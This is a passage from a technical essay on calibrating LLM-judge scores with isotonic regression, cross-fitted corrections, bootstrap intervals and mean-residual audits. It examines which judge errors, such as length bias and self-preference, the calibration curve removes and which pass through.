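
The correction would do nothing without cross-fitting. An isotonic fit preserves the average of its labels, so the residuals from the curve fitted to all the labels always sum to zero, however bad the curve is. Held-out residuals don't have to sum to zero.

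The correction can repair any error that shifts the average, whether the cause is a curve that is too low at the bottom of the range, an overfitted first stage, or a shape the curve cannot follow. The repair is approximate because the residuals come from curves fitted to 40 labels, while the calibrated average uses the curve fitted to all 50. The correction does not change individual calibrated scores. If the curve is 0.1 too high for half the responses and 0.1 too low for the other half, the average residual is zero and the correction has no effect.

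The formula also shows how much the judge contributes. When the labelled responses are a random sample, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

Var(f(S)) / n + Var(Y − f(S)) / m

Suppose there are 1,000 responses and 50 labels with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the calibrated score correlates with the label at 0.7. The standard deviation is then 0.175 for the calibrated scores and about 0.18 for the residuals. The standard error is 0.026, compared with 0.035 for the average of the 50 labels alone. Reaching the same precision without a judge would take about 94 labels. If the correlation were 0.5, using the judge with the 50 labels would be as precise as using about 66 labels alone.

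These calculations assume that every response had the same chance of being labelled. If the chances differ but are known, the evaluator can divide each residual by the probability e_i that its response was labelled:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [ f(S_i) + (L_i / e_i)(Y_i − f⁻ⁱ(S_i)) ]

Here L_i is 1 for labelled responses and 0 for the others. A labelled response that had a one-in-ten chance of being labelled counts ten times, representing itself and nine similar unlabelled responses. The current library accepts these probabilities when they are known. According to its documentation, hand-picked cases and voluntary ratings can reverse the result of a comparison, because each response's chance of being labelled is unknown.

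Correcting a target system's average requires labels for that system's own responses. Suppose a curve fitted on the base system gives the target an average of 0.70, but experts would give it 0.62. The residuals on the base system average about zero, so adding them leaves the estimate at about 0.70. If experts label 50 of the target's responses, the residuals on those responses will average around −0.08, and adding them will bring the estimate close to 0.62. The curve can still come from the base system, because the identity holds for any f. The target's residuals then don't need cross-fitting, provided the curve was not fitted to labels for the same prompts.

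### Why the interval has to include the curve's error

For 1,000 calibrated scores with a standard deviation of 0.175, the usual standard error of the mean is 0.0055, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.011. This calculation treats the curve as known, but the evaluator fitted it to 50 labels, and another 50 would have produced a different curve. If the curve is 0.03 too high across the range, every calibrated score is 0.03 too high, and averaging more of them doesn't reduce the error.

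In the example, the true standard error is about 0.026, nearly five times larger. An interval of 0.011 on either side would contain the true average only about a third of the time. If the judge scored 100,000 responses, the interval would contain it even less often, because it would shrink to about 0.001 on either side while most of the error remained. Intervals that ignore the curve's error also failed badly in Landesberg and Narayan's tests.

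Their first remedy is a jackknife, which measures how much the average changes when part of the labelled sample is missing. The evaluator leaves out one fold of labels, refits the curve to the rest, and recalculates the average over all n responses. Doing this for each of the K folds gives K averages, V₁ to V_K, with mean V̄. The variance due to the curve is then

((K − 1) / K) × Σ (V_k − V̄)²

Suppose five folds give averages of 0.60, 0.62, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.59. Their squared distances from their mean of 0.61 add up to 0.0010, and the jackknife multiplies this sum by 4/5 to get 0.0008. An ordinary sample variance would divide the sum by 4. The jackknife uses a much larger factor because any two refitted curves share most of their labels and so differ far less than curves from separate samples would.

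The evaluator adds this variance to the ordinary variance, which is 0.0055², or about 0.00003. The square root of the total is about 0.029, so the interval is the estimate plus or minus about 0.056. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in the curve. Landesberg and Narayan found that the curve accounted for about 90% of the variance at 1,000 responses with 5% labelled. They recommend buying more labels when this share is above 50% and more prompts when it is below 20%.

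The jackknife measures how much the estimate varies but doesn't correct any bias in it. Its formal guarantee requires the average to respond smoothly to small changes in the curve, and Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that the steps in an isotonic fit complicate this. A variance calculated from five numbers is imprecise, so even if everything else were ideal, using the standard multiplier of 1.96 with five folds would reduce coverage from 95% to about 88%. In the paper's tests, the jackknife intervals were wider than the naive ones but still too narrow.

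The paper therefore recommends a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the whole study. The evaluator randomly draws prompts from the original set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. Each drawn prompt keeps all of its responses, scores and labels, because a hard prompt can lower every system's results together. The evaluator then refits the curve to the new set's labels and recalculates the corrected estimate. After 2,000 repetitions, the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the estimates. Each repetition refits the curve to its own set of labels, so the spread includes both sources of error. In the paper's tests, these intervals came close to the intended 95% coverage.

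The bootstrap redraws any resample with fewer than 30 labels. This rarely happens with 50 labels, but someone with only 20 would keep just the unusual resamples that contain more labels than the real sample, and the interval would probably be too narrow. The procedure also chooses between monotone and two-stage calibration once, on the full data, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about that choice.

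The current library calculates intervals by default from a formula that groups responses by prompt and includes the error from fitting the curve. It still offers the bootstrap, the former default, as an option.

None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the curve is wrong for a system without labels. In a synthetic example from the library's documentation, two systems called production and candidate answered the same 20 prompts. Ten of production's responses had labels, and none of candidate's did. The library estimated production's average at 0.786, with an interval from 0.696 to 0.876, and candidate's at 0.824, with an interval from 0.766 to 0.882. Candidate's interval is narrower despite its lack of labels because it leaves out the possibility that production's curve is wrong for candidate.

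The library estimated the difference between the systems at 0.038, with an interval from −0.027 to 0.102. The interval extends about 0.065 on either side, rather than the 0.107 it would if the two averages were independent, because the systems share their prompts and their curve, so some of the errors cancel in the subtraction. An error in the curve that affects only candidate would not cancel, and an error of 0.038 would be enough to erase the difference, so the library would not have declared a winner even if the interval had excluded zero. Its documentation advises labelling at least 20 randomly chosen responses from each system.

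## What must be true for the curve to give correct averages?

In the library's example, the estimate for candidate relied on a curve fitted only to production's labels. One quantity determines how far such an estimate is from the truth. If E_T stands for an average over the target system's responses, then

E_T[Y] − E_T[f(S)] = E_T[Y − f(S)]

The left side is the true average minus the calibrated average, and the right side is the target system's mean residual. The equation is the identity behind the corrected estimate, rearranged and applied to the target system, so it holds for any judge, curve and gold label.

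The calibrated average is therefore correct exactly when the mean residual is zero. Landesberg and Narayan call this condition mean transport, because the curve has to carry over from the base system to the target. The condition can fail because the base system has too few labels to estimate its own curve accurately, an error that shrinks as labels are added. It can also fail because the target's responses deserve different labels from the base system's responses at the same judge score, and more base labels won't fix that.

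### Same prompts, different style

Suppose every response in a test gets a 7 from the judge. Concise answers that score 7 have an average gold label of 0.70, and padded ones 0.50, because the judge rewards padding and the experts don't. Half of the base system's answers are padded, so the curve converts a 7 to 0.60. Two target systems then answer the same prompts:

| System | Padded answers | Calibrated average | True average | Mean residual |
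|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Target A | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Target B | 80% | 0.60 | 0.54 | −0.06 |

The estimate for Target B is 0.06 too high, although neither the prompts nor the judge has changed. Comparing judge scores across the systems would not expose the error, since all three have the same scores. Padding is one possible cause, and Landesberg and Narayan also point to self-preference, where a judge scores its own model's writing too generously.

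A much stronger condition, mean sufficiency, would rule out such errors altogether. It requires that once the judge score is known, nothing else about the prompt or the response helps to predict the gold label:

E[Y | X, A, S] = μ(S)

Here X is the prompt, A is the response, and μ is a function that never decreases. Few judges can satisfy mean sufficiency. If a judge always gives the same response the same score, the condition implies that it never ranks a response above one with a higher expected label. Any length bias violates the condition. Two-stage calibration relaxes it by replacing the score with the index. In the example, an index that included length could assign 0.70 to concise answers and 0.50 to padded ones, which would correct Target B's average. A feature missing from the index, such as flattery, could still cause the same kind of error.

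Mean transport can hold without mean sufficiency, as it does for Target A. Padding predicts the label among Target A's responses too, but the curve is 0.10 too low for the concise half and 0.10 too high for the padded half, so the errors cancel. An intermediate condition is that the average label at each judge score is the same for the target as for the base system. The average would then be correct however the target's scores were distributed, provided the base labels were enough to estimate the curve accurately at those scores. Mean transport is weaker than either condition, and an evaluator can test it with a modest number of labels from the target system.

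### The expected label rises with the score

Isotonic regression assumes that E[Y | S] never falls as S rises. If this assumption is false, the base system's average changes little, because the fit preserves the average label whatever the true shape. Larger errors can arise when the target's scores are distributed differently from the base system's.

Suppose 30% of the base system's responses score 8, with an expected label of 0.80, and 10% score 9, with an expected label of 0.60 because many of them are padded. With enough labels, isotonic regression gives both scores the pooled value of 0.75. If 10% of the target's responses score 8 and 30% score 9, the labels for those responses average 0.65. The curve is then 0.10 too high on 40% of the target's responses, which raises the target's estimated average by 0.04.

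An evaluator can detect a fall like this by plotting the average label in each band of scores before fitting anything, or by comparing the held-out errors of the monotone and two-stage fits, as Landesberg and Narayan suggest. But a small sample gives weak evidence. Of 50 labels, about 15 would belong to responses that scored 8 and five to responses that scored 9. If labels at each score have a standard deviation of 0.2, the observed difference has a standard error of about 0.10, so a true fall of 0.20 could easily be mistaken for noise.

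### The labels come without hidden selection

The curve also assumes that the labelled responses at each score are typical of all the responses at that score. Voluntary ratings often break this assumption. Suppose 60% of users whose response scored 7 were satisfied, but only 5% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 15% of dissatisfied ones. Out of every 1,000 such users, 30 satisfied and 60 dissatisfied users leave ratings. The curve then converts a 7 to 0.33 instead of 0.60.

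Cross-fitting can't detect this error, because the held-out labels come from the same volunteers and their residuals average about zero. The *CJE* documentation lists random labelling among the conditions the library cannot check. To find the error, the evaluator needs information from outside the ratings, for example from following up with a random sample of users that includes those who gave no rating.

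Choosing which responses to label based only on the judge score is much less harmful. If the evaluator labels more low-scoring responses than high-scoring ones, the average label at each score is still right, but averages over the whole sample need weights. *CJE* recommends sampling at random within bands of judge scores so that the labels cover the full range.

Selection on other features is easier to overlook. In their list of assumptions, Landesberg and Narayan require every response to have some chance of being labelled, and require that chance to be unrelated to the label once the prompt, response and score are known. An unweighted curve needs a stricter condition because its only input is the score. Suppose experts label concise answers four times as often as padded ones because they take less time to read. The choice depends only on the response, so the listed condition holds. But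 four-fifths of the labels at a score of 7 belong to concise answers, and the curve gives 0.66 instead of 0.60. When Landesberg and Narayan derive the corrected average, they exclude this case by making the stricter assumption that, among responses with the same calibration index, the chance of being labelled is unrelated to the label.

Weighting can correct for selection if the selection rates are known, even when selection depends on the label itself. *CJE* gives the example of an archive that kept 80% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones. Weighting the positives by 1.25 and the negatives by 5 restores the original proportions.

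### The labelled scores cover the range in use

Clamping gives scores outside the labelled range the value at the nearest end of the curve, without direct evidence that this value is right. Suppose 20% of a target system's responses score above every labelled response, and the curve ends at 0.80, so clamping gives them all 0.80. If expected labels keep rising with score and cannot exceed 1, the true value for these responses lies between 0.80 and 1, and the system's average could be up to 0.04 too low. If the high scores instead come from responses that mislead the judge, the labels could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the average could be as much as 0.16 too high.

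An evaluator can check coverage without collecting more labels by calculating the share of the target's scores that fall outside the labelled range. Landesberg and Narayan give a REFUSE-LEVEL warning when this share exceeds a limit, 5% by default, and the curve is nearly flat across the lowest or highest tenth of the labelled scores. In that case, they recommend reporting bounds and labelling more responses in the uncovered region.

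The flatness requirement seems backwards for a clamped curve. Clamping probably causes a larger error if the curve is still rising steeply at its last labelled score than if it has already levelled off. The share of scores outside the labelled range is a safer guide by itself.

With few labels, the share of responses outside the labelled range can exceed the limit by chance. If m randomly chosen responses have labels and no scores tie, an average of 2/(m + 1) of the same system's other responses will score outside that range. That is 3.9% with 50 labels and more than 5% with fewer than 39. The check can also miss gaps within the range, because it uses only the lowest and highest labelled scores. A single labelled response with a score of 2 extends the range down to 2, even if the next lowest is 6 and most of the target's responses score between 3 and 5.

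### The judge and its prompt stay fixed

The curve converts scores from one judge with one rubric and one set of model settings. Suppose the provider updates the judge model, and the new version marks every response one point lower. A response that used to score 7, which the curve converts to 0.60, now scores 6, which it converts to 0.50. A system tested after the update will look 0.10 worse than an identical system tested before it. Changing the Claude Sonnet version in the essay study caused a shift of about this size.

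To detect such a change, the evaluator can keep a fixed set of old responses and score them again from time to time. Landesberg and Narayan propose comparing the old and new rankings of these responses with Kendall's τ, a measure of how often two rankings agree on the order of a pair. This comparison would miss the update in the example, because taking a point off every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but comparing the scores themselves would reveal it.

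When the judge changes, an evaluator who has kept the labelled responses can refit the curve without buying new labels. The gold labels don't depend on the judge, so the new version can score the same responses. Recording the exact model version, rubric and settings with each score makes it easier to tell when a refit is necessary.

The relation between scores and labels can also change while the judge stays the same. For example, users may come to expect more and give lower satisfaction ratings to the same kind of answer. Rescoring old responses would not detect this change. Only fresh gold labels can reveal it, which is why Landesberg and Narayan recommend periodically retesting the mean residual.

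### The gold label measures what matters

Calibration can make the judge score predict the gold label, but it can't correct a gold label that measures the wrong thing. Landesberg and Narayan assume that for any prompt and response, the expected gold label equals the expected verdict of an ideal evaluator after full deliberation. Suppose a company uses customers' ratings at the end of a support chat as its gold label, but wants to know whether their problems stay solved. A confident wrong answer may earn a high rating and lead to a second call the next day. The ranking of systems by solved problems could then be wrong even if the mean residual were zero for every system.

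No test that relies on the company's ratings can detect this error. The company would need the slower measurement, such as whether the customer called again within a month, for at least some chats. Landesberg and Narayan treat the choice of gold label as a governance question outside their method.

If a stronger language model supplies the gold labels and rewards padding as much as the judge does, padded answers get both high scores and high labels, and the residuals look normal despite the bias. Causal Judge Evaluation gave the judge and the labelling model identical instructions in its main test, so their agreement is limited evidence that people would agree too.

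### Auditing a target system

Mean transport is the condition that an evaluator can test directly. For each target system, Landesberg and Narayan recommend getting gold labels for 50 to 200 randomly drawn responses. The evaluator subtracts the calibrated score from each label and uses a one-sample t-test to check whether the mean residual differs from zero. The evaluator must not have used these labels to fit the curve. The same test can be applied to a new month of traffic or a particular group of users.

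Suppose 100 residuals have a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so the mean is 2.5 standard errors below zero. If the true mean residual were zero, the probability of a result at least this far from zero would be about 0.014. This p-value is below the usual 5% level, so the system fails the audit.

If the system passes, the evaluator reuses the curve. If it fails, the evaluator can refit the curve with labels from that system, rely on gold labels alone, or refuse to report a level, meaning an absolute figure such as "this system averages 0.62". Landesberg and Narayan also recommend reporting the estimated bias and its direction. They mention adding the mean residual to the calibrated average, but they prefer refusing or refitting because adding the residual corrects only the mean.

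That preference is hard to justify for an evaluator who wants only the mean and has a random audit sample. Making the correction every time is safer than waiting for a failed test, since a system can pass while its average is still biased. The correction need not reduce precision either. In the earlier example, the error of a curve fitted to 50 labels contributed about 0.025 to the standard error. Adding the mean residual cancels the curve's error and replaces it with the residuals' own standard error of 0.02.

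Testing many systems makes false alarms more likely. If ten systems all satisfy mean transport and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one fails at the 5% level is about 40%. Landesberg and Narayan therefore suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures. With four systems, Bonferroni lowers the threshold to 1.25%, so the system with a p-value of 0.014 now passes, only because the evaluator audited three others at the same time. The correction makes the evaluator less likely to reject a curve that gives correct averages, but more likely to trust one that doesn't, which is the more dangerous mistake.

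### How much bias can a pass hide?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a bias of a given size. With 100 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the audit fails a system when the observed mean residual is more than 1.96 × 0.02, or about 0.039, from zero. A true bias of 0.039 would be caught only half the time, because the observed mean is as likely to fall short of the threshold as to exceed it. For 80% power, the true bias has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold:

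(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.2/√100 ≈ 0.056

With the same standard deviation, the smallest biases that audits of different sizes detect with 80% power are:

| Labels per system | One system, 5% level | Four systems, Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.079 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 0.040 | 0.047 |

Evaluators often care about smaller differences. Landesberg and Narayan chose their default thresholds for studies meant to detect differences of about 0.02 between systems. An audit would need about 785 labels to detect a bias of that size with 80% power.

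A guide to an earlier version of the library, also by Landesberg and Narayan, shows an audit of 48 responses with a mean residual of +0.007 and an interval from −0.05 to +0.06. The result is "PASS", with the explanation that the calibration "is still valid". The evidence doesn't support that wording, because the interval includes biases of 0.05 in either direction. The current library also has the outcomes INCONCLUSIVE and, for curves that nobody has audited, NOT_CHECKED.

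A stricter rule would require the whole interval to lie within a margin that the evaluator chose beforehand. With 100 labels, the interval extends 0.039 on either side of the observed mean residual, so that mean would have to be within 0.011 of zero to meet a margin of 0.05. The 48-response audit would not pass. When the audit is small, a system usually passes the ordinary test but fails this stricter one.

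The calculation treats the fitted curve as fixed, which is right for testing whether that curve gives the correct average for the target. We need more evidence to conclude that the judge treats the two systems differently, because the base labels may have produced a poor curve. If uncertainty in the curve adds a standard error of 0.025, the combined standard error is 0.032, and the smallest difference detectable with 80% power rises to about 0.09. Landesberg and Narayan recommend including this uncertainty by applying the jackknife to the residuals.

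Opposite errors can also cancel in the mean. Suppose the curve is 0.10 too high for coding prompts and 0.10 too low for general conversation, and the target's prompts are split equally between the two. The mean residual is zero, and the average is correct. If coding later grows to 80% of the prompts, the curve will overstate the average by 0.06. Landesberg and Narayan suggest testing subgroups separately, or dividing the responses into ten bands and testing each. But with 100 labels, each band has only ten, enough to detect a bias of about 0.18 in a single band with 80% power. An evaluator who expects the mix of prompts to change will learn more by testing a few large groups.

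### Rankings need assumptions too

Ranking two systems doesn't require either average to be exactly right. Applying the identity to each and subtracting gives

true difference = calibrated difference + (mean residual of A − mean residual of B)

If the curve overstates only one of two systems, it can reverse their order. For example, if A has a calibrated average of 0.72 with a mean residual of −0.06, and B has 0.70 with a mean residual of zero, their true averages are 0.66 and 0.70, so B should rank first. If the curve overstated both by 0.06, the difference between them would still be correct.

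Landesberg and Narayan say that evaluators can postpone the audit when they need only a ranking, but warn that biases specific to one system can invert rankings. Postponing it is reasonable when the calibrated gap between systems is much larger than any plausible difference in bias. *CJE*, the current documentation, is more cautious and says that the true difference "can have either sign" when one system's scores are calibrated with another's curve. The library calculates how large a difference in calibration error would erase the observed gap, or reduce it to a margin set in advance, but the evaluator still has to judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

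A failed range check creates a similar problem, because Landesberg and Narayan's procedure then withholds the system's average but still reports its rank. If many of system A's responses score above the labelled range and expected labels keep rising there, clamping understates A's average. If A leads anyway, correcting this error would not remove its lead, but if A trails by a little, it may actually be ahead.

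Audits are also less sensitive to a difference in bias between two systems than to the bias of one system, because both mean residuals have sampling error. With 100 labels per system, a residual standard deviation of 0.2 and independent samples, the smallest difference in bias detectable with 80% power is 0.079. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 1,570 labels per system. Comparing the systems on gold labels alone would take about 2,450 labels per system for the same precision, if the gold labels have a standard deviation of 0.25. Auditing both systems on the same prompts can lower these numbers.

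## Which errors in judge scores does the curve remove, and which pass through?

Labelling enough responses to audit several systems is expensive, so it matters how many of a judge's errors the curve removes without an audit. In an early guide to their software, Landesberg and Narayan list three faults of raw scores: higher scores often predict lower quality, standard confidence intervals are wrong, and the scale is arbitrary. They recommend "treating your judge as a sensor that must be calibrated". They open a later guide by calling judge scores "noisy and biased".

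As a general principle, Landesberg and Narayan propose that the evaluator express well-supported assumptions, such as that labels rise with the judge score, as a closed convex set and project onto it. Each justified restriction then brings "free variance reduction".

The principle does not imply the stronger claim that the projection filters out exploitable score error, meaning any part of the judge score that a system can raise without raising the gold label. But a reader could easily infer that claim, and there is a reasonable argument for it.

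### The argument for a filter

With unlimited labels from the base system, and expected labels that rise with the score, the fitted curve is f(s) = E[Y | S = s]. It follows that

E[Y − f(S) | S = s] = 0 for every score s

The judge's score alone doesn't reveal whether its calibrated value is too high or too low. If the judge gave top scores too freely, the responses with those scores have low labels, so the curve maps the scores to low values. If responses scored between 0.5 and 0.7 have equally good labels, the curve is flat there, and a system gains nothing by moving its responses from 0.5 to 0.7. In general, a higher score raises the calibrated value only to the extent that higher scores came with better labels in the labelled sample.

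The curve's corrections are accurate for the base system's responses, but they don't prevent scoring errors when a target system pads more of its answers, as Target B did in the earlier example.

The comparison with a sensor has the same weakness. A correction table works well for a thermometer that always reads two degrees high. But if the thermometer also reads higher in direct sunlight, a table made in the shade will be wrong in the sun, no matter how many readings went into it. Whether the curve removes an error depends on the kind of error.

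### Errors of scale

With enough labels, the curve completely removes errors of scale. If the judge's score is a strictly increasing function of the expected label, even a nonlinear or compressed one, the curve learns its inverse.

HealthBench is a collection of medical responses that physicians graded against written criteria. *CJE* reports that two judges overstated the share of criteria that these responses met, by 24.5 and 13.0 percentage points. After calibration on 5% of the physicians' labels, the estimates were within 1.4 to 2.1 points of the average over all the labels. This is good evidence that calibration corrected the level, but not much evidence about the judges. The 5% sample contained about 1,400 labels, and the average of that many independent yes-or-no labels has a standard error of at most 1.3 points, so randomly generated scores would have given a similar result, as in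 the hospital study.

The curve cannot restore distinctions that the judge didn't make. If a judge gives full marks to every response worth more than 0.7, the curve assigns them all their average label in the base system, say 0.80. A better system whose top-marked responses average 0.90 will also get 0.80 for them. Calibration corrects the value of the top mark, but the evaluator would need a harder rubric or a finer scale to see the improvement.

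### Noise in the labels

Isotonic regression averages out noise in the gold labels, not in the judge scores. In the eight-response example, if each label has random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging reduces it to 0.07 in the block of two and 0.06 in the block of three. The other three responses, which scored 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8, are each in their own block, so the noise in their labels isn't reduced.

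Any label noise that remains becomes part of the curve. If the expert had marked the last response 0.95 instead of 0.80, the curve would assign 0.95 to every response with a judge score of 0.8 or more, whichever system produced it. Systems with many high scores would gain from that one generous mark. A small labelled sample can therefore introduce an exploitable error that was absent from the judge's scores.

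### Score differences inside a flat block

The argument holds within a flat block. In the example, raising a response's raw score from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves its calibrated score unchanged, whether the increase comes from better work or from padding.

The curve gives every score in a block the same calibrated value, which is desirable if the expected label really is the same across the block. If noisy labels produced the block, the curve also removes real improvements within it. The evaluator can't tell from the fitted curve which case applies, but refitting it to bootstrap samples helps, since a block whose ends move a lot between samples is probably due to noise.

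More labels shrink the accidental flat blocks. Where the true curve rises steadily, eight times as many labels make a typical block half as wide. Flat blocks therefore give lasting protection only where the expected label stays the same or falls as the score rises. Elsewhere, an accurate curve gives a higher calibrated value to every higher score.

### Random noise in the judge

Random variation between judge calls affects the curve in a different way. For a simple case, let the expected labels of the base system's responses have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and let the judge report each response's expected label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. If both are normally distributed, the true calibration curve is a straight line:

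f(s) = 0.50 + λ(s − 0.50), where λ = 0.20² / (0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.80

The curve's slope is less than 1 because a high score is partly due to noise, so the expected label is closer to the mean than the score is. This is called regression to the mean. More noise makes the curve flatter.

Flattening does little to correct the score of any single response. If two responses both deserve 0.60 but the judge gives one 0.50 and the other 0.70, their calibrated scores are 0.50 and 0.66, so the gap shrinks only from 0.20 to 0.16. A real difference of 0.20 would shrink by the same proportion. Over all responses, calibration reduces the typical error from 0.100 to 0.089. Averaging four judge calls per response and fitting the curve to those averages would reduce it to 0.049, if the errors of the four calls are independent.

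In the average for a system, the noise itself nearly cancels. Over 1,000 responses, judge noise of 0.10 moves the average score by only about 0.003. But the flattening doesn't cancel. If a target system's expected labels average 0.60, with the same spread as before, its raw scores also average 0.60, and the curve converts them to an average of

0.50 + 0.80 × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.58

The calibrated average understates the improvement by a fifth, even though the judge is not biased toward either system. A system that is 0.10 worse than the base system would get a calibrated average of 0.42 instead of its true 0.40. Using four judge calls per response raises λ to 0.94 and gives the better system 0.594. Random noise in a judge can therefore violate mean transport, and the error grows with the distance between the target system and the base system.

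### Bias towards length, flattery or a model's own writing

Now suppose a preference for padding replaces the random noise. Padding varies among the base system's responses, is unrelated to their quality, and raises or lowers their scores by an amount with the same standard deviation of 0.10. The joint distribution of scores and labels is the same as before, so the calibration curve is too. No method that uses only pairs of scores and labels can distinguish random noise from a preference for long answers.

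A system can't use the judge's random noise to raise its average, because it doesn't control the noise, which cancels over many responses. It can raise its average by padding every answer. If extra padding adds 0.10 to each judge score, the calibrated average rises by 0.08 while the average label stays the same, so the curve removes only a fifth of the increase.

The discount depends on how much the base system's responses vary in padding. If they all contain the same amount, the labelled sample has no cases where padding raised the score without raising the label. The slope λ is then 1, apart from other noise, and the whole 0.10 passes through.

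The curve removes a preference that affects every response equally, because it is only an error of scale. If the judge adds 0.10 for a polite opening and every system uses one, the curve fitted to the labelled sample already corrects for it. Whether the curve removes self-preference depends on which model wrote the labelled responses. If the base system is a different model from the judge, the sample has no responses from the judge's own model, so the extra score the judge gives those responses passes through.

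We can trace such an error response by response using the curve fitted to the eight responses. Suppose a second system's responses deserve the same labels, but their style raises every judge score by 0.1. The curve is clamped at 0.80 for scores above 0.8.

| Original judge score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated score before | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
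| Calibrated score after adding 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gain | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The raw average rises by 0.10 and the calibrated average by 0.0875, from 0.45 to 0.5375. The average label is still 0.45.

The reduction from 0.10 to 0.0875 per response comes entirely from clamping the response that moved to 0.9. The flat blocks don't contribute to it, although three responses gain nothing from moving within them. Each response takes the calibrated score its neighbour on the right had before, so the list as a whole loses one 0.10 at the bottom and gains another 0.80 at the top. The total gain is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, or 0.0875 per response, wherever the steps lie in between. A straight line from 0.10 to 0.80, clamped at the same point, would give the same result.

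Flat blocks concentrate the gain in fewer responses without reducing it. This can help a system that inflates its scores selectively. If only the four responses just below a step gain 0.1, the raw average rises by 0.05, but the calibrated average still rises by 0.0875. Whether a system can inflate scores this selectively depends on how it is selected or trained. The inflated responses would have a mean residual of −0.0875 against gold labels, which a large enough audit would detect.

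### Scales that drift between prompts

A judge may also be lenient on one kind of prompt and strict on another. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, warns that a judge's absolute scale can drift across prompts and domains. On HealthBench, Landesberg and Narayan found that two judges differed by up to 73 percentage points within some categories of criteria. A curve that uses only the score applies the same correction in every category, so it can correct the overall average but leave large errors within individual categories.

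Drift does less damage to comparisons between systems that answer the same prompts. If the judge adds 0.10 to the score of every answer to a coding prompt, a straight calibration curve raises all the systems' calibrated scores equally, and the increase cancels when the evaluator subtracts one system's average from another's. With a stepped curve, it cancels only roughly, because the extra 0.10 may move one system's answer over a step and leave another's on the same flat block.

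Differences between prompts can also make the curve too steep for comparing answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg) describes a judge whose scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47. Using those scores to pick the best of four answers to a prompt captured only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random choice. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, because the scores tracked how good the answers to a prompt tended to be better than they tracked which of those answers were good.

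A calibration curve fitted across prompts mixes the judge's ability to compare answers to different prompts with its ability to compare answers to the same prompt. For example, a score difference of 0.10 might correspond to a label difference of 0.08 between answers to different prompts, but only 0.03 between answers to the same prompt. The curve would then overstate the gap between two systems that answer the same prompts, because the 0.03 figure is the one that applies to them. The evaluator can check for this by labelling both systems' answers to some prompts and comparing the label differences with the calibrated score differences.

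### Reversing systems but not responses

A curve that never falls can give two responses the same score, but it cannot reverse their order. If the judge scores a padded answer above a better concise one, a curve fitted on the judge score either keeps the padded answer ahead or ties the two.

In 2024, Berta, Bach and Jordan proved that isotonic regression preserves the convex hull of the ROC curve for classifiers with yes-or-no labels. The ROC curve plots the share of positive cases a classifier accepts against the share of negative cases it accepts, at each cut-off. Its convex hull is the outer boundary formed by the best trade-offs between the two. If an evaluator uses the judge to accept or reject responses, calibrating therefore keeps those trade-offs but adds no better ones.

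Averages behave differently. Here are two systems with two responses each, calibrated with the same curve:

| System | Judge scores | Raw average | Calibrated scores | Calibrated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.8, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70 |

System A leads on raw scores and B leads after calibration. The curve maps 0.5 and 0.7 to the same value, so A's advantage on its second response disappears. It maps 0.8 to a value 0.20 higher than 0.7, so B's advantage on its first response grows. If the curve is right, calibration has corrected a mistake in the ranking.

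The correction is fragile, however, because the step at 0.8 comes from one label. If the expert had given that response 0.60 instead of 0.80, PAVA would have assigned 0.60 to the four highest scores, and the two systems would have tied. A reversal is suspect if it disappears when evaluators refit the curve without a few labels. This is one reason the interval on the difference should include uncertainty about the curve.

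The curve can reverse the order of two systems' averages only if A has a larger share of its responses above some thresholds and B has a larger share above others. A rising step curve is a starting value plus a series of upward steps, and each step raises a system's calibrated average by the step's height times the share of the system's responses that score above it. If A's share is at least as large as B's at every threshold, every step raises A's average at least as much as B's, so A's calibrated average can't be lower. In the table, all of A's responses score above 0.6, compared with half of B's, but half of B's score above 0.75, compared with none of A's. The order of their calibrated averages therefore depends on the shape of the curve.

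A rising curve may therefore fail to correct a wrong ranking of two systems, which is the correction an evaluator would most want. Suppose two systems give equally good answers, but one pads all of its answers and gains 0.1 on every score. At least as large a share of its scores is above any threshold, so no rising curve can give it the lower average. If the padding also makes the answers slightly worse, calibration still can't rank the systems correctly, however many labels the evaluator buys for the base system.

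Plain isotonic regression only partly fixes the first problem in the early guide, that higher scores often predict lower quality. If labels fall as scores rise across the whole range, the fit is a flat line at the average label. All systems then tie, so worse work no longer scores higher, but the scores don't show which system is better. A two-stage fit can follow the decline if the labelled sample contains enough evidence of it.

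### What a length covariate can remove

Adding response length to the first stage gives the curve information that the score lacks. Landesberg and Narayan say that conditioning on length "removes this confounder" from the relation between scores and labels. This description is fair when three conditions hold.

The labelled responses have to vary in length. If every labelled answer has about 200 words, the labels don't show how the judge scores 600-word answers, and the estimate for a verbose target depends on extrapolation. The obvious remedy is to label responses from several systems, including verbose ones.

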